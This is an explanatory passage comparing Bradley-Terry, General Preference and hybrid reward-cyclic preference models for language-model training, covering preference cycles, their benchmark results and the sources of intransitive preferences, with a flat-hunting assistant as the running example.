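A preference model that processes every pair of responses together needs a lot of computation when there are many responses. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the General Preference Model, which needs less. It gives each response a list of numbers and combines two lists with a skew-symmetric formula. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea back to skew-symmetric bilinear utility.

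When each response has two numbers, it is like a hand on a clock that beats any other hand less than half a turn clockwise from it. Hands at 12, 4 and 8 form a loop, because 12 beats 4, 4 beats 8, and 8 beats 12. If the second number is the same for every response, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Zhang and colleagues tested both models on four sets of artificial cycles. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, and Bradley-Terry predicted between 50% and 63%. Bradley-Terry could not have done well, because any set of scores gets at least one comparison wrong in each cycle of three.

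On RewardBench, a standard test of whether a model picks the better response, the General Preference Model scored up to 82.3% and Bradley-Terry scored 74.9% when both were built on Gemma-2B-it, a small language model. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap was only 1.3 points. Later results suggest that much of the Gemma gap came from a weak Bradley-Terry baseline. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained their own versions on Gemma-2B-it and got 81.0% for the General Preference Model and 79.8% for Bradley-Terry.

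Huang and colleagues also found that the General Preference Model can't always represent a response that beats every member of a loop, as flat D does. On the clock, the other three hands would all have to be less than half a turn ahead of D's, but they are spread around the whole dial. Longer lists of numbers help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length, there are some loops for which the model can't represent such a winner.

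Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model therefore adds a score to the cyclic part:

$$s(x,y)=r(x)-r(y)+v_x^{\top}Wv_y.$$

Here $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the lists of numbers, and $W$ is the skew-symmetric table that combines them. A response that beats everything can get a high $r$. The split resembles Jiang and colleagues' split between a ranking and a cycle. On artificial data with a cycle and an overall winner, the hybrid learned to recognise the winner faster than the General Preference Model and ended up more accurate.

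The gains on ordinary tests are smaller. The table gives each model's best result on RewardBench 2, a harder version of RewardBench, and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often another language model rates an assistant's responses above a reference model's. The AlpacaEval figures adjust for response length and come from assistants whose training differed only in the preference model.

| Test and preference model's base | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
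|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B-it | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Gemma-2B-it | 40.1% | 40.4% | 43.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.6% | 41.1% | 40.6% |

Huang and colleagues raised the hybrid's last two figures to 44.8% and 41.9% with a training schedule that relies mostly on the scores at first and gives the cyclic part more weight later. Reversing the order produced worse results than using no schedule.

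These improvements are weak evidence that cycles matter in ordinary use. Most of RewardBench 2 tests whether a model can pick the best of four responses, so the hybrid could do better there even if no preferences formed a cycle. Huang and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's results on questions with several equally good answers, but the reported percentages are consistent with a lead of one question out of 102 over the best rival. They also found that the hybrid's cyclic part seems to capture some of the ranking, so its size doesn't show how cyclic people's preferences are.

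### Whose cycles these are

None of this work shows that a model has learned one person's lasting cycle. Munos and colleagues define a preference as the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers one response to another. This pools the raters, so a loop may arise as in Condorcet's paradox. In the other two studies, the researchers started from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses that an AI system rated for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and made loops by changing which quality decided each comparison. Someone who judges different pairs on different features could produce a similar loop, but these loops don't record any person's choices.

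*REBEL* (2024), a paper on a related training method, names both sources of loops: pooling groups who disagree, and people judging different pairs on different features. An assistant needs to know which source produced the loop because they call for different responses. If the loop comes from pooling, each user may have a consistent ranking, and a mixed policy would give her a random response instead of the one she wanted. Pairwise answers from many people can't identify the source on their own. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of training methods, reports a proof that such data don't identify the different types of rater, and that researchers need rankings of three or more responses.

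The developers of a flat-hunting assistant should first record which user gave each answer and check whether each person's own choices form a ranking. If one user has a lasting cycle, the new models can represent it, but the assistant still has to pick a flat. A Nash policy would draw one at random and, unless the developers prevent it, draw again each time she asked. That is harmless if the assistant only makes suggestions. If it can also reserve flats and cancel reservations, each new draw could cost her a fee, so the assistant should keep the first result unless she asks for a change or a better flat appears.
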